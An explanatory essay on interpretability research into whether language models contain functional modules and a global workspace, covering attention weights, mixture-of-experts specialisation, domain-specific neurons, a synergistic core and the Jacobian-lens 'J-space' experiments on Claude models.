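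The researchers could also have gotten "pie" by copying a finished answer, the same problem He and Wu faced with relay. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate experiment to rule this out. If the item is absent from the original text, a pointer to it should fail, but a finished answer would still appear in the output.

The reflexive method shows how a restriction in the architecture can affect what a network learns. In "Tim loves tea", masking prevents the position of "Tim" from receiving information about "tea", because "tea" comes later. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a "Tim" whose vector contains "tea". Instead, it learns to find "tea" first and retrieve a pointer to "Tim" from there. Researchers could not have inferred from the attention formula that the model mixes three methods, or that the mixture changes in the middle of a long list.

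### Attention weights and attention in psychology

Part of the appeal of the architectural argument comes from the word "attention". In psychology, attention means selecting some information for further processing at the expense of the rest. Someone counting basketball passes may fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking across the court. Dehaene and Naccache attribute this to the limited workspace, which also slows people down when they try to do two things at once.

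Positions compete within an attention head because its weights must add up to one. But each head has its own weights at every position, so no single limit applies to the whole network. A model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer makes 1,600 such selections for every token, and a position that gets no weight from one head can get nearly all the weight from another. The weights also vary by degree, whereas according to global workspace theory, information enters the human workspace suddenly and completely, in what neuroscientists call ignition.

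Self-attention also works differently from attention in the brain. Butlin and colleagues note that attention in the brain often strengthens or weakens neurons' responses, which researchers frequently attribute to feedback from higher areas. Self-attention compares all available positions in parallel, with no feedback within the layer. It therefore only loosely resembles attention in the brain, even if a trained network sometimes uses it for a similar purpose.

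A large attention weight doesn't even show that a position had a large effect on the head's output. The head multiplies each weight by a value vector, which may be close to zero. In the earlier example with weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91, suppose the values are the single numbers 4, 4 and 0. The output is about 0.4, and all of it comes from the two positions with weights of 0.05, because the third position's value is 0.

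A trained attention head's weights must add up to one even when no position contains relevant information. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on a default position, often the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Elhage and colleagues found that the value vectors at these positions are small, so they multiplied each attention weight by the size of the value vector when they drew their diagrams. He and Wu dealt with the same problem in their designed workspace by adding an empty option that could win the competition, so the modules did not have to broadcast anything.

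Even a large value vector can have little effect on the model's answer, because later layers may not read the direction the head writes in, or may erase what it wrote. A position in the later layers may also contain much information from other tokens. The induction head matches on a copy of "Vera" stored at "Holm", which that head's attention weights alone would not reveal. To find out what information the head used and whether it mattered, researchers have to trace where the vector's contents came from and change them.

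## Whether trained networks contain modules

A global workspace serves specialised subsystems, which nobody designs into an ordinary transformer. Whether training produces them depends partly on what "module" means, because people use the word in three senses.

- A block is a part that engineers separate from the rest in the design.
- A cluster is a group of neurons with strong weights between them and weak weights to other neurons.
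- A functional module is a part that does a specialised job largely independently of the rest.

Workspace theory needs functional modules, and a network can have blocks, clusters or functional modules without having the other two. The story-reading model that He and Wu built had four blocks, but one of them did all the lookups. A cluster can also lack a specialised job. Suppose two identical copies of a network run side by side and their outputs are averaged. No weights connect the copies, so they form two perfect clusters, but both do the same work and either could do it alone.

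A network can also divide functions between neurons when neither its architecture nor the sizes of its weights show a boundary. Suppose two neurons in one layer receive the same two inputs, one with weights (1, 1) and the other with weights (1, −1). The first computes the sum and the second computes the difference, and removing either neuron doesn't change the other's output. An architecture diagram shows only a single layer, and a method that groups neurons by the size of their weights can't separate these two because every weight has size 1.

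### Experts in the design

Many recent language models have blocks called experts. In these mixture-of-experts models, a layer has many small MLPs in place of one large one. A learned matrix, the router, turns a token's vector $h$ into a score for each expert. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores, the set $S$, and adds up their outputs using weights $s_e$ computed from the scores:

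$$\mathrm{MoE}(h)=\sum_{e\in S}s_e\,\mathrm{MLP}_e(h).$$

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and runs 8 of them for each token. Engineers adopted the design mainly because it saves computation, but the name "expert" suggests that one might handle law and another chemistry.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found little sign that experts specialise by subject in the three models they studied. They sorted the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, into nine fields, and listed the experts with the highest average routing weight for each field. When they compared two fields, about 87 per cent of the experts on either list were on both. A small "standing committee" of experts received most of the routing weight in every field. However, by default they measured routing at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice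 prompts often end the same way whatever the subject, so some of the overlap may come from the format.

Other researchers have found experts with narrower functions. *Self-Routing* (2026) studied a router with no parameters of its own and found that experts from the middle layers onward tended to receive recognisable types of token, such as punctuation, function words or numbers. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes early experts that join pieces of words, middle experts that keep syntax consistent, deeper experts that retrieve knowledge of a field, and late experts that enforce formatting. One expert in the open model OLMoE handled patent and legal citations.

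*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains why token type and topic are hard to separate. The router is a linear map, so it gives similar scores to tokens with similar vectors. A token's vector depends mostly on the token itself in early layers and more on context in later layers. In the first layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, "apple" activated mostly the same experts in everyday text and in text about programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers. On this account, specialisation comes from how the model arranges its representations rather than from the router itself. The paper also mentions a Mistral model whose experts specialise very little, probably because its developers started training with experts copied from a single ordinary network.

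An expert that receives many legal tokens may still not matter for legal questions. *What Gets Activated* (2026) tested how much experts associated with a domain matter by changing their routing weights. On mathematics questions, the Mixtral model scored 82.1 per cent with the weights of its mathematics experts raised and 78.1 per cent with them lowered. For a Qwen model, the difference was just over one percentage point. These experts contribute to mathematics, but their effects are smaller than one would expect from a mathematics module.

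In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reconciled much of this evidence by looking at neurons inside the experts. They measured how much each neuron contributed to a layer's output on texts from a domain, using its activation, the size of the vector it writes and the routing weight of its expert. They then selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer. In six models, the neurons selected for two samples from the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for different domains and about 6 per cent for random sets. Most of this difference remained when they compared only tokens that appeared in every domain, so vocabulary doesn't explain most of it.

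These specialised neurons did not fill whole experts, but some experts held more than their share of the neurons that Zhou and colleagues had selected for one domain only. Such experts made up 13 to 23 per cent of the total and held 66 to 83 per cent of the domain's exclusive neurons. They also contained neurons for other domains, so the functional boundaries run through the experts. The router tended to send a domain's tokens to these experts. This explains how some researchers could find experts used more for one domain while others found no clear division by subject.

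### Specialised units in dense networks

In a dense model every token passes through every neuron, so any division of labour must come from training. Before 2025, researchers often looked for it in the weights. In weight clustering, they treated the network as a graph and searched for tightly connected groups of neurons. In weight masking, they set as many weights as possible to zero without hurting performance on a task, to find the ones the task requires. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) cites Csordás and colleagues (2020) and Hod and colleagues (2021) as evidence that modularity sometimes emerges without anyone designing it.

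More recent studies mostly start from activations. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked out the units (single entries in the residual stream after a layer) whose activations differed most between the two. In ten models, ablating the top 0.125 per cent of units lowered scores on language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. They also had five models continue "The quick brown fox" after ablation. With a random 1 per cent of units ablated, four models wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" and the fifth wrote "jumped over the lazy lamb". With the top 1 per cent ablated, all five produced gibberish.

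If a model produces gibberish after some of its units are set to zero, that is weak evidence that those units form a language module, because a model that has stopped working altogether also produces gibberish. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a few neurons in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for units with large differences in activation will tend to find these neurons, and just storing their values less precisely can ruin a model. Setting them to zero may therefore destroy the model's language whether or not they belong to a language network. Random units are a poor control because they will seldom include such outliers.

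The method also did badly outside language. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for reasoning in only three of the ten models, and units for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe) in only four. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the search in 16 models, five of which also process images. Ablating the selected 1 per cent of units did not hurt the matching task significantly more than ablating random units or the least active ones. Ablating units found with arithmetic even hurt performance on theory of mind more than ablating units found with stories about false beliefs.

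Results for grammar are somewhat better. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablating the 1 per cent of units most relevant to a grammatical phenomenon reduced accuracy by an average of 7.61 per cent across seven models, compared with 1.68 per cent for random units. Hanna and colleagues avoided the problem of outliers by comparing circuits, which they found by patching in activations from other inputs. In models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they studied five language tasks, covering grammar and word meaning, and five other tasks that required facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation. If the language tasks relied on one module, their circuits should have shared many connections. The median overlap was only 15 per cent, barely above the 11 per cent between language tasks and the rest. But a circuit for one language task performed better on other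 language tasks than on the remaining five, so the circuits may work in similar ways without sharing many parts.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for functional modules in dense models. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains, which in people rely on different brain networks. Each problem came with a slightly altered version that had a different answer, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", which need "are" and "is". They gave each MLP neuron the score

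$$a_i=(z_i-z_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i},$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are its activations on the two versions and $m$ is the model's preference for the first answer over the second. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit of activation raises the preference by 0.5, its score is 1. A neuron that responds strongly to the change but has no influence on the answer gets 0.

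The top 0.1 per cent of neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average when the tasks came from the same domain and by 3.0 per cent when they didn't. Han and colleagues then took the top neurons for one task and, during another task, replaced those neurons' activations with their activations from the altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 per cent within a domain and 2.5 per cent across domains.

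| Source of the neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Setting activations to zero or to their averages gave similar results. For comparison, Han and colleagues analysed GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons divided into language and everything else, but not into three types of reasoning. GPT-2 can represent the meanings of words about people and objects, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to explain the finer division in the other models. But GPT-2 is also much smaller than those models, so it can't replace an untrained control.

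Shared format is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template of two worked examples followed by a new case. Zhou and colleagues found that in mixture-of-experts models, the neurons selected for multiple-choice questions and for open-ended text on the same subject overlapped by only 35 per cent, compared with more than 60 per cent between samples in the same format. Han and colleagues controlled for similarity of meaning between prompts, but that may not remove the effect of format.

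The specialised neurons aren't fully separate either. Their 3.0 per cent overlap across domains is low, but far above the 0.05 per cent or so expected from two random sets of 0.1 per cent. Other experiments suggest more sharing. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that ablating units for theory of mind also impaired pragmatics, the ability to work out what is meant beyond the literal words, and appeared to affect the tracking of objects in a story. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) imitated aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The experimenters could disrupt particular functions, such as grammatical fluency, but the profiles of impairment were highly entangled.

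The choice of measure also affects which language seems to have its own structure in a network. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), ablating neurons selective for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models tested, while ablating neurons selective for English had no clear selective effect in 12 of them. Most of the models had some language-specific structure, but this asymmetry reversed under a different measure of importance.

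### A core that combines information

Workspace theory also requires a system to combine information from its different parts. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for this by measuring synergy, which is information that several sources give jointly and none gives alone. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a light comes on only if the coins match. You can't learn anything about the light from one coin, but seeing both gives you the one bit needed to know whether it is on. If the coins were instead glued together so they always land the same way, and the light came on for heads, each coin would give the same full bit, and the information would be redundant.

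For two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ and a target $Y$, the total information divides into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{redundant}+\text{unique}_1+\text{unique}_2+\text{synergistic}.$$

For the matching coins this is 1 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 1. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) explains that standard information theory gives only three equations for these four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition of one part, usually redundancy, and no definition is best for every purpose.

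Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had models write 100-token answers and recorded the size of each attention head's output at every token. For each pair of heads, they calculated how much synergistic and redundant information the two current sizes carried about the next two. They averaged the results for each head and ranked the heads from most redundant to most synergistic. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. The experts of a DeepSeek model had the same pattern.

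In Pythia-1B, whose developers saved copies throughout training, this core was absent at the start and formed gradually. The architecture never changed, so learning must have produced the core. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' outputs more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered scores on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads lowered them least. But the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random ones are spread throughout the network, so some of the extra damage may come from disrupting neighbouring layers together. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would separate the two explanations.

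Fine-tuning gave further evidence that the core matters. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved a small Qwen model more when it changed only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it changed the more redundant half or a random half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no such difference.

A synergistic core is not a module, because a functional module does its job largely by itself, whereas synergistic information disappears when one of its sources is missing. Neither coin has a specialised job in predicting the light. Riedl and Rosas point out that synergy requires parts that differ, because identical parts can supply only redundant information. But two coins that land independently differ enough without being specialised.

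Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also report that redundancy had a more "modular" organisation than synergy. The modules are groups in a graph in which they joined heads according to the information the heads shared. Heads in the same group have statistically related activity, but they need not have strong weights between them or do a specialised job.

The synergy measure is too coarse to show that the core is a global workspace, although synergy in the brain is high in regions that some neuroscientists associate with one. The measure is based on the size of a head's output rather than what the output represents, covers only two heads at a time, and omits the MLPs. Two heads can also jointly predict what happens next without either broadcasting anything to the rest of the network.

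### Specialised parts and the workspace

The first of the four workspace conditions requires several specialised subsystems that can work in parallel. The neurons that Han and colleagues found come closest to meeting it. Neurons for different domains often lie in the same layers, where they compute at the same time, and disrupting one domain's neurons has little effect on the other domains. However, this shows only that other tasks can be done without those neurons, not that the neurons together take in information, process it and pass on a result, as a subsystem does.

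Han and colleagues suggest one such exchange, in which language neurons process the text and reasoning neurons then work on the result. Their ablations give this little support, because disrupting the top language neurons hardly affected reasoning. The neurons that prepare text for reasoning may lie outside the top 0.1 per cent, or reasoning may not depend on the language neurons in this way. Finding out would require tracing what passes from one group to the other.

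Large trained models probably have specialised parts, so they probably meet the condition on a loose reading. There is much weaker evidence that they meet a stricter reading, on which each part works without access to most of what the others are doing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not claim to have found such encapsulated processors, and notes that language models have "no obviously separable input processors". Its argument for a workspace does not settle whether the components that use the workspace divide into modules.

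## A workspace that appears in training: the J-space experiments

According to global workspace theory, people can usually report what is in their workspace. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic started from this idea in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They searched trained models for representations of things the models could say, rather than for modules, and then tested whether these representations also performed the other functions of a workspace. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

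### The Jacobian lens

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream vector after layer $\ell$ at position $t$. A small change to this vector passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries some of it to later positions, so the final-layer vectors at position $t$ and every later position shift a little. For very small changes, the shift at each position equals the change multiplied by a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry of this matrix gives the effect of one number in the earlier vector on one number in the final vector.

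The Jacobian is different for every prompt and every pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over source positions $t$, over target positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to a model's training data:

$$J_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}.$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $L$ is the final layer and $N$ is the number of terms in the sum.

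To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own last steps, which are a rescaling and the unembedding $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

This is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across contexts.

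The averaging matters because the Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to mention a concept with its use of the concept in that prompt. Suppose, for example, that strengthening a direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of ten prompts. In the one prompt about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 3. From that prompt alone, the direction seems to stand for "eight". Over all ten prompts, the average increase is 1 for "spider" and only 0.3 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

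Two older methods also turn activations into lists of tokens. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to activations in the middle of the network, as if $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, and in earlier layers it mostly produces fragments. The tuned lens learns a map at each layer that predicts the model's final output, and it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a prompt that the model answered with "red" after identifying the planet as Mars, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from about two fifths of the way through the network. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token but the best at finding intermediate steps, even when Gurnee and colleagues averaged over only ten prompts.

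Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests a reason in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. A map fitted by regression picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept, including conclusions that later layers will draw from it. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing, so it stays closer to what the activation already contains. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows mathematically that the averaged Jacobian approximates the best linear readout of the model's outputs, and traces the approximation's errors to the network's nonlinearity and to activations that don't follow a normal distribution.

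### A sparse set of directions

Each row of the matrix $W_UJ_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. There are more tokens than dimensions, so weighted sums of these J-lens directions can usually reach any point in the stream, and a J-space that included all such sums would exclude nothing. But only a few of the directions are strongly active at once, so Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations that are weighted sums of at most $k$ J-lens directions, with no negative weights. They usually set $k$ to 25 or less.

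Suppose, for example, that $k=1$ and three tokens have the two-dimensional directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The J-space is then three rays from the origin. The activation (3, 4) lies in it, because it is 5 times the third direction. The activation (4, 3) lies outside it. The nearest point in the J-space is (2.88, 3.84), which is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is (1.12, −0.84).

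The same neuron can read from both J-lens directions and other directions, and the J-lens directions change from layer to layer. The J-space is therefore not a group of neurons or a separate compartment of the network.

Most of the experiments swap one concept for another. To replace "spider" with "ant", the experimenters measure how much of each direction an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. If $V$ has the two directions as its columns, $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse and $\sigma$ exchanges two numbers, then

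$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big).$$

An activation with 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant". The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same.

### Report

In the first of five tests, Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the model reports what is in its J-space. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the J-lens list, and the model said "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, it said "Rugby".

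Some success here is guaranteed, since the lens picks directions by their effect on what the model says. The experimenters also asked a harder question, whether the model could report a concept equally well from outside the J-space. They built a vector for each concept without the lens, by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component typically held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance (roughly, of the squared length).

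The experimenters then repeated the swaps with each part scaled to the same size. The J-space component put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 88 per cent for pure J-lens directions and 5 per cent for the remainder. Even that 5 per cent depended on the J-space, since it fell to zero when they held the relevant J-lens directions at their original values, which prevented later layers from writing the concept back into them.

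The model could also report a concept that it wasn't about to output. The experimenters told it that they might have injected a thought, and added the direction for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model didn't start writing about lightning, but named it when reporting the thought. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the injected one in most trials.

### Control on request

Gurnee and colleagues next told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens list included "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared in the list and then, in later layers, "seven". The copied sentence contained no trace of either task.

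Priming explains part of this result. Just mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think of the concept left it about as active as just mentioning it did. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant reduced its presence well below that level, so the model has some control over both raising and lowering a concept's presence.

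One test avoided priming by never naming the target. The model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When it was asked for the next word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens lists for the passage. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech, the lists included "adjective" at three positions in the same passage. The model must have used the grammatical information both times, but it put the word "adjective" into the J-space only when the answer required it.

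### Steps in a computation

The third test concerned steps that the model never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. In Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) applies the lens to a similar prompt in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and finds "spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24 of 34. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of effect with rhymes that the model had chosen before writing them.

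On 50 questions with one unspoken step, swapping that step produced the answer that fitted the new one in 70 per cent of trials for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the step took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer. This suggests that the swap was not just replacing one finished answer with another. If the "spider" direction already contained some "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

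The experimenters also built representations of the unspoken steps without the lens, as they had for reports. In 90 questions, swapping the J-space components of these representations changed the answer as intended 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the remainders, which held most of the variance, changed it as intended 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the J-space stayed fixed.

When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 was at the top of its J-lens list about 71 per cent of the way through the network, 42 slightly later and 49 only in the final layers. Patching in average activations for other values, which doesn't use the lens, changed the answer at the same depths. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 greatly raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead favoured 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same inserted number had different effects because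 different operations remained.

Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, with only its result appearing there.

### One swap for several questions

A workspace should make one piece of information available to many processes. In the fourth test, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the capital, language and continent of France. The model's answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The intervention was the same each time, so the model must have combined the new country with the question in each prompt. This resembles recombination, He and Wu's term for when a receiver uses a message to look something up instead of passing on a finished answer.

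The swap worked less consistently across a wider set of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. It produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At ordinary strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials about countries and in none about number words. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space, which is consistent with the model using some other representation in those cases.

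### Tasks that bypass the J-space

In the fifth test, Gurnee and colleagues gave passages to Sonnet 4.5 without naming the language, and swapped the language in the J-space for another. When the passage was in Spanish and they swapped in French, the effect depended on the task.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
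| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Notice a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the model's answers followed the swap almost every time in the first two kinds of task and hardly changed in the last two. The language's name appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all four tasks. Someone who read only the lists would have concluded that the model used the J-space for all of them.

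In a second experiment, the model used the J-space for line length only when it had to report the length or do something new with it. The model read text with lines of a fixed width. When it continued the text, it broke its lines at about the right place, so it was evidently tracking their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and swapping the forties for the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the experimenters asked for the length of a 46-character line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S".

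### Removing the contents

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the J-space's contents more broadly, by setting activation along the ten most active J-lens directions to zero at every position across a range of layers. They spared the directions for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer. When they covered the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell from near perfect to near zero, while predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

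They then ran a set of fourteen tasks.

| Almost unaffected | Well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Questions with an unspoken step |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions |
| Classifying sentiment | Summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Translating |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies, simple ciphers and sonnets |

School mathematics problems fell in between. The model did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately, probably because the written text held intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

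Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but these categories don't quite fit the results. The paper lists the recall of a single fact as automatic, yet performance on trivia questions fell sharply. It also suggests that a task could be defined as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but that would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition. The experiments with Spanish and line lengths are better evidence because they compare different uses of the same information and don't depend on how anyone classifies the tasks.

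Ablation also changed how models describe experience. With part of the J-space removed, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently about its own processing, but its writing was flat and mechanical. Its description of a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years was also flat and mechanical, so the effect is not specific to self-description.

### Layers, capacity and connections

The J-space behaves like a workspace only in the middle of the network, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through, where the same concepts tend to stay in the lists from one position to the next. In earlier layers, the lens mostly produces noise, and in later layers, the lists only predict the next token.

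These measurements all use the lens, so the boundary could be an artefact of the method. To check without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two countries and put the result in place of the country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]". They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, it was close to the activation for one country or the other, and it switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed. This switching resembles the ignition that workspace theorists describe in the brain, though the experimenters leave open whether it is the same kind of competition.

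To estimate the J-space's capacity, *J-Space* added J-lens directions to a reconstruction of each activation until the next direction improved it no more than a random one would. In the middle layers, the reconstruction typically used about 25 directions. Together, they never explained more than 10 per cent of an activation's variance beyond what random directions explained. The paper notes that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the dimensions or holds a tenth of the information.

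It also doesn't mean that the model can hold 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any time across the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words on a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them were present after the model had read only the first few. The model seems to have been representing the category through its members.

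The connections are also unusually broad. Two components can use the residual stream to pass information that no other component reads, so access to the stream doesn't amount to broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP responds to a direction, on a scale where a typical random direction scores 1. J-lens directions scored up to about 10 in the middle layers, while the directions that single neurons write to scored about 1.

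They also looked for attention heads that copy J-lens directions strongly between positions without confusing one concept with another. The best 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers did this far better for J-lens directions than any heads did for the comparison sets, which included the same directions randomly rotated. Zeroing these heads had the following effects, compared with zeroing random heads from the same layers.

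- Only 67 per cent of the top 25 J-lens tokens stayed in the top 25 at the most affected layers, compared with 86 per cent for random heads.
- The model's likeliest next token changed at 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent.
- The rate at which the model reported injected thoughts fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while random heads caused no loss.

The strong MLP response may partly reflect the fact that the lens selects directions in which small changes affect later output. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens tends to select directions that act like those in which small disturbances to a system grow fastest. They take no position on whether such directions form a workspace. The attention heads are stronger evidence of broadcast, because removing them nearly eliminated a behaviour that depends on carrying concepts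 between positions but left most of the model's other predictions unchanged.

### What the design and the training objective left open

A transformer's design doesn't separate J-lens directions from any others, since every layer has access to the whole residual stream. In the blank transformer described earlier, a small change to the stream passes through unaltered and never reaches another position, so $J_\ell$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. One could still calculate its J-lens directions and define a J-space, but the lens would show only the tokens that the current token's embedding already favours. Nothing in the network would compute "spider" from a description of webs, or use it to find a number of legs.

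No training objective specified a workspace either. Anthropic's research summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the J-space was already present in the pretrained model, which was trained only to predict text. Later training changed some of the J-space's contents. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the division between a workspace and other processing appeared because it is useful for flexible planning.

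Nanda gives an example of why a shared direction for a concept might be useful. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which of them will be needed. Many circuits can produce the concept of basketball and many can use it, so sharing one direction is efficient, much as it is for programmers to agree on a common interface. The shared direction is less useful if only one circuit ever uses what another produces.

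The architecture still matters, because it supplies the shared stream and limits the number of steps in a pass. The form of the output may matter too. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space consists of words because these models can only produce tokens, and they predict that a language model that also generates images could develop a visual part. But the design doesn't determine which directions the network shares or which tasks use them. Finding out that a model's line breaks bypass the J-space, while its answers about line length depend on it, requires testing the trained network.

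Researchers don't yet know how early in pretraining the J-space forms or how it depends on a model's size. Outside researchers can now study both questions because Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offers lenses for open models. The open repository *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* has begun to collect measurements at 24 points in that model's training.

### Single tokens and other limits

The main limitation is that the lens can name only single-token concepts. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". This makes negative results hard to interpret. The number-word swaps may have failed because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because its representation of "three" doesn't match the direction for that token.

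Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with a "template lens". They had Claude write passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, and averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear. They then adjusted the averages to bring out what distinguishes each word from the rest. The resulting directions identified "blackmail" and "photosynthesis". Swapping the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven also changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German, which swapping the directions for the first fragments of their names couldn't do. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) continues work on the problem.

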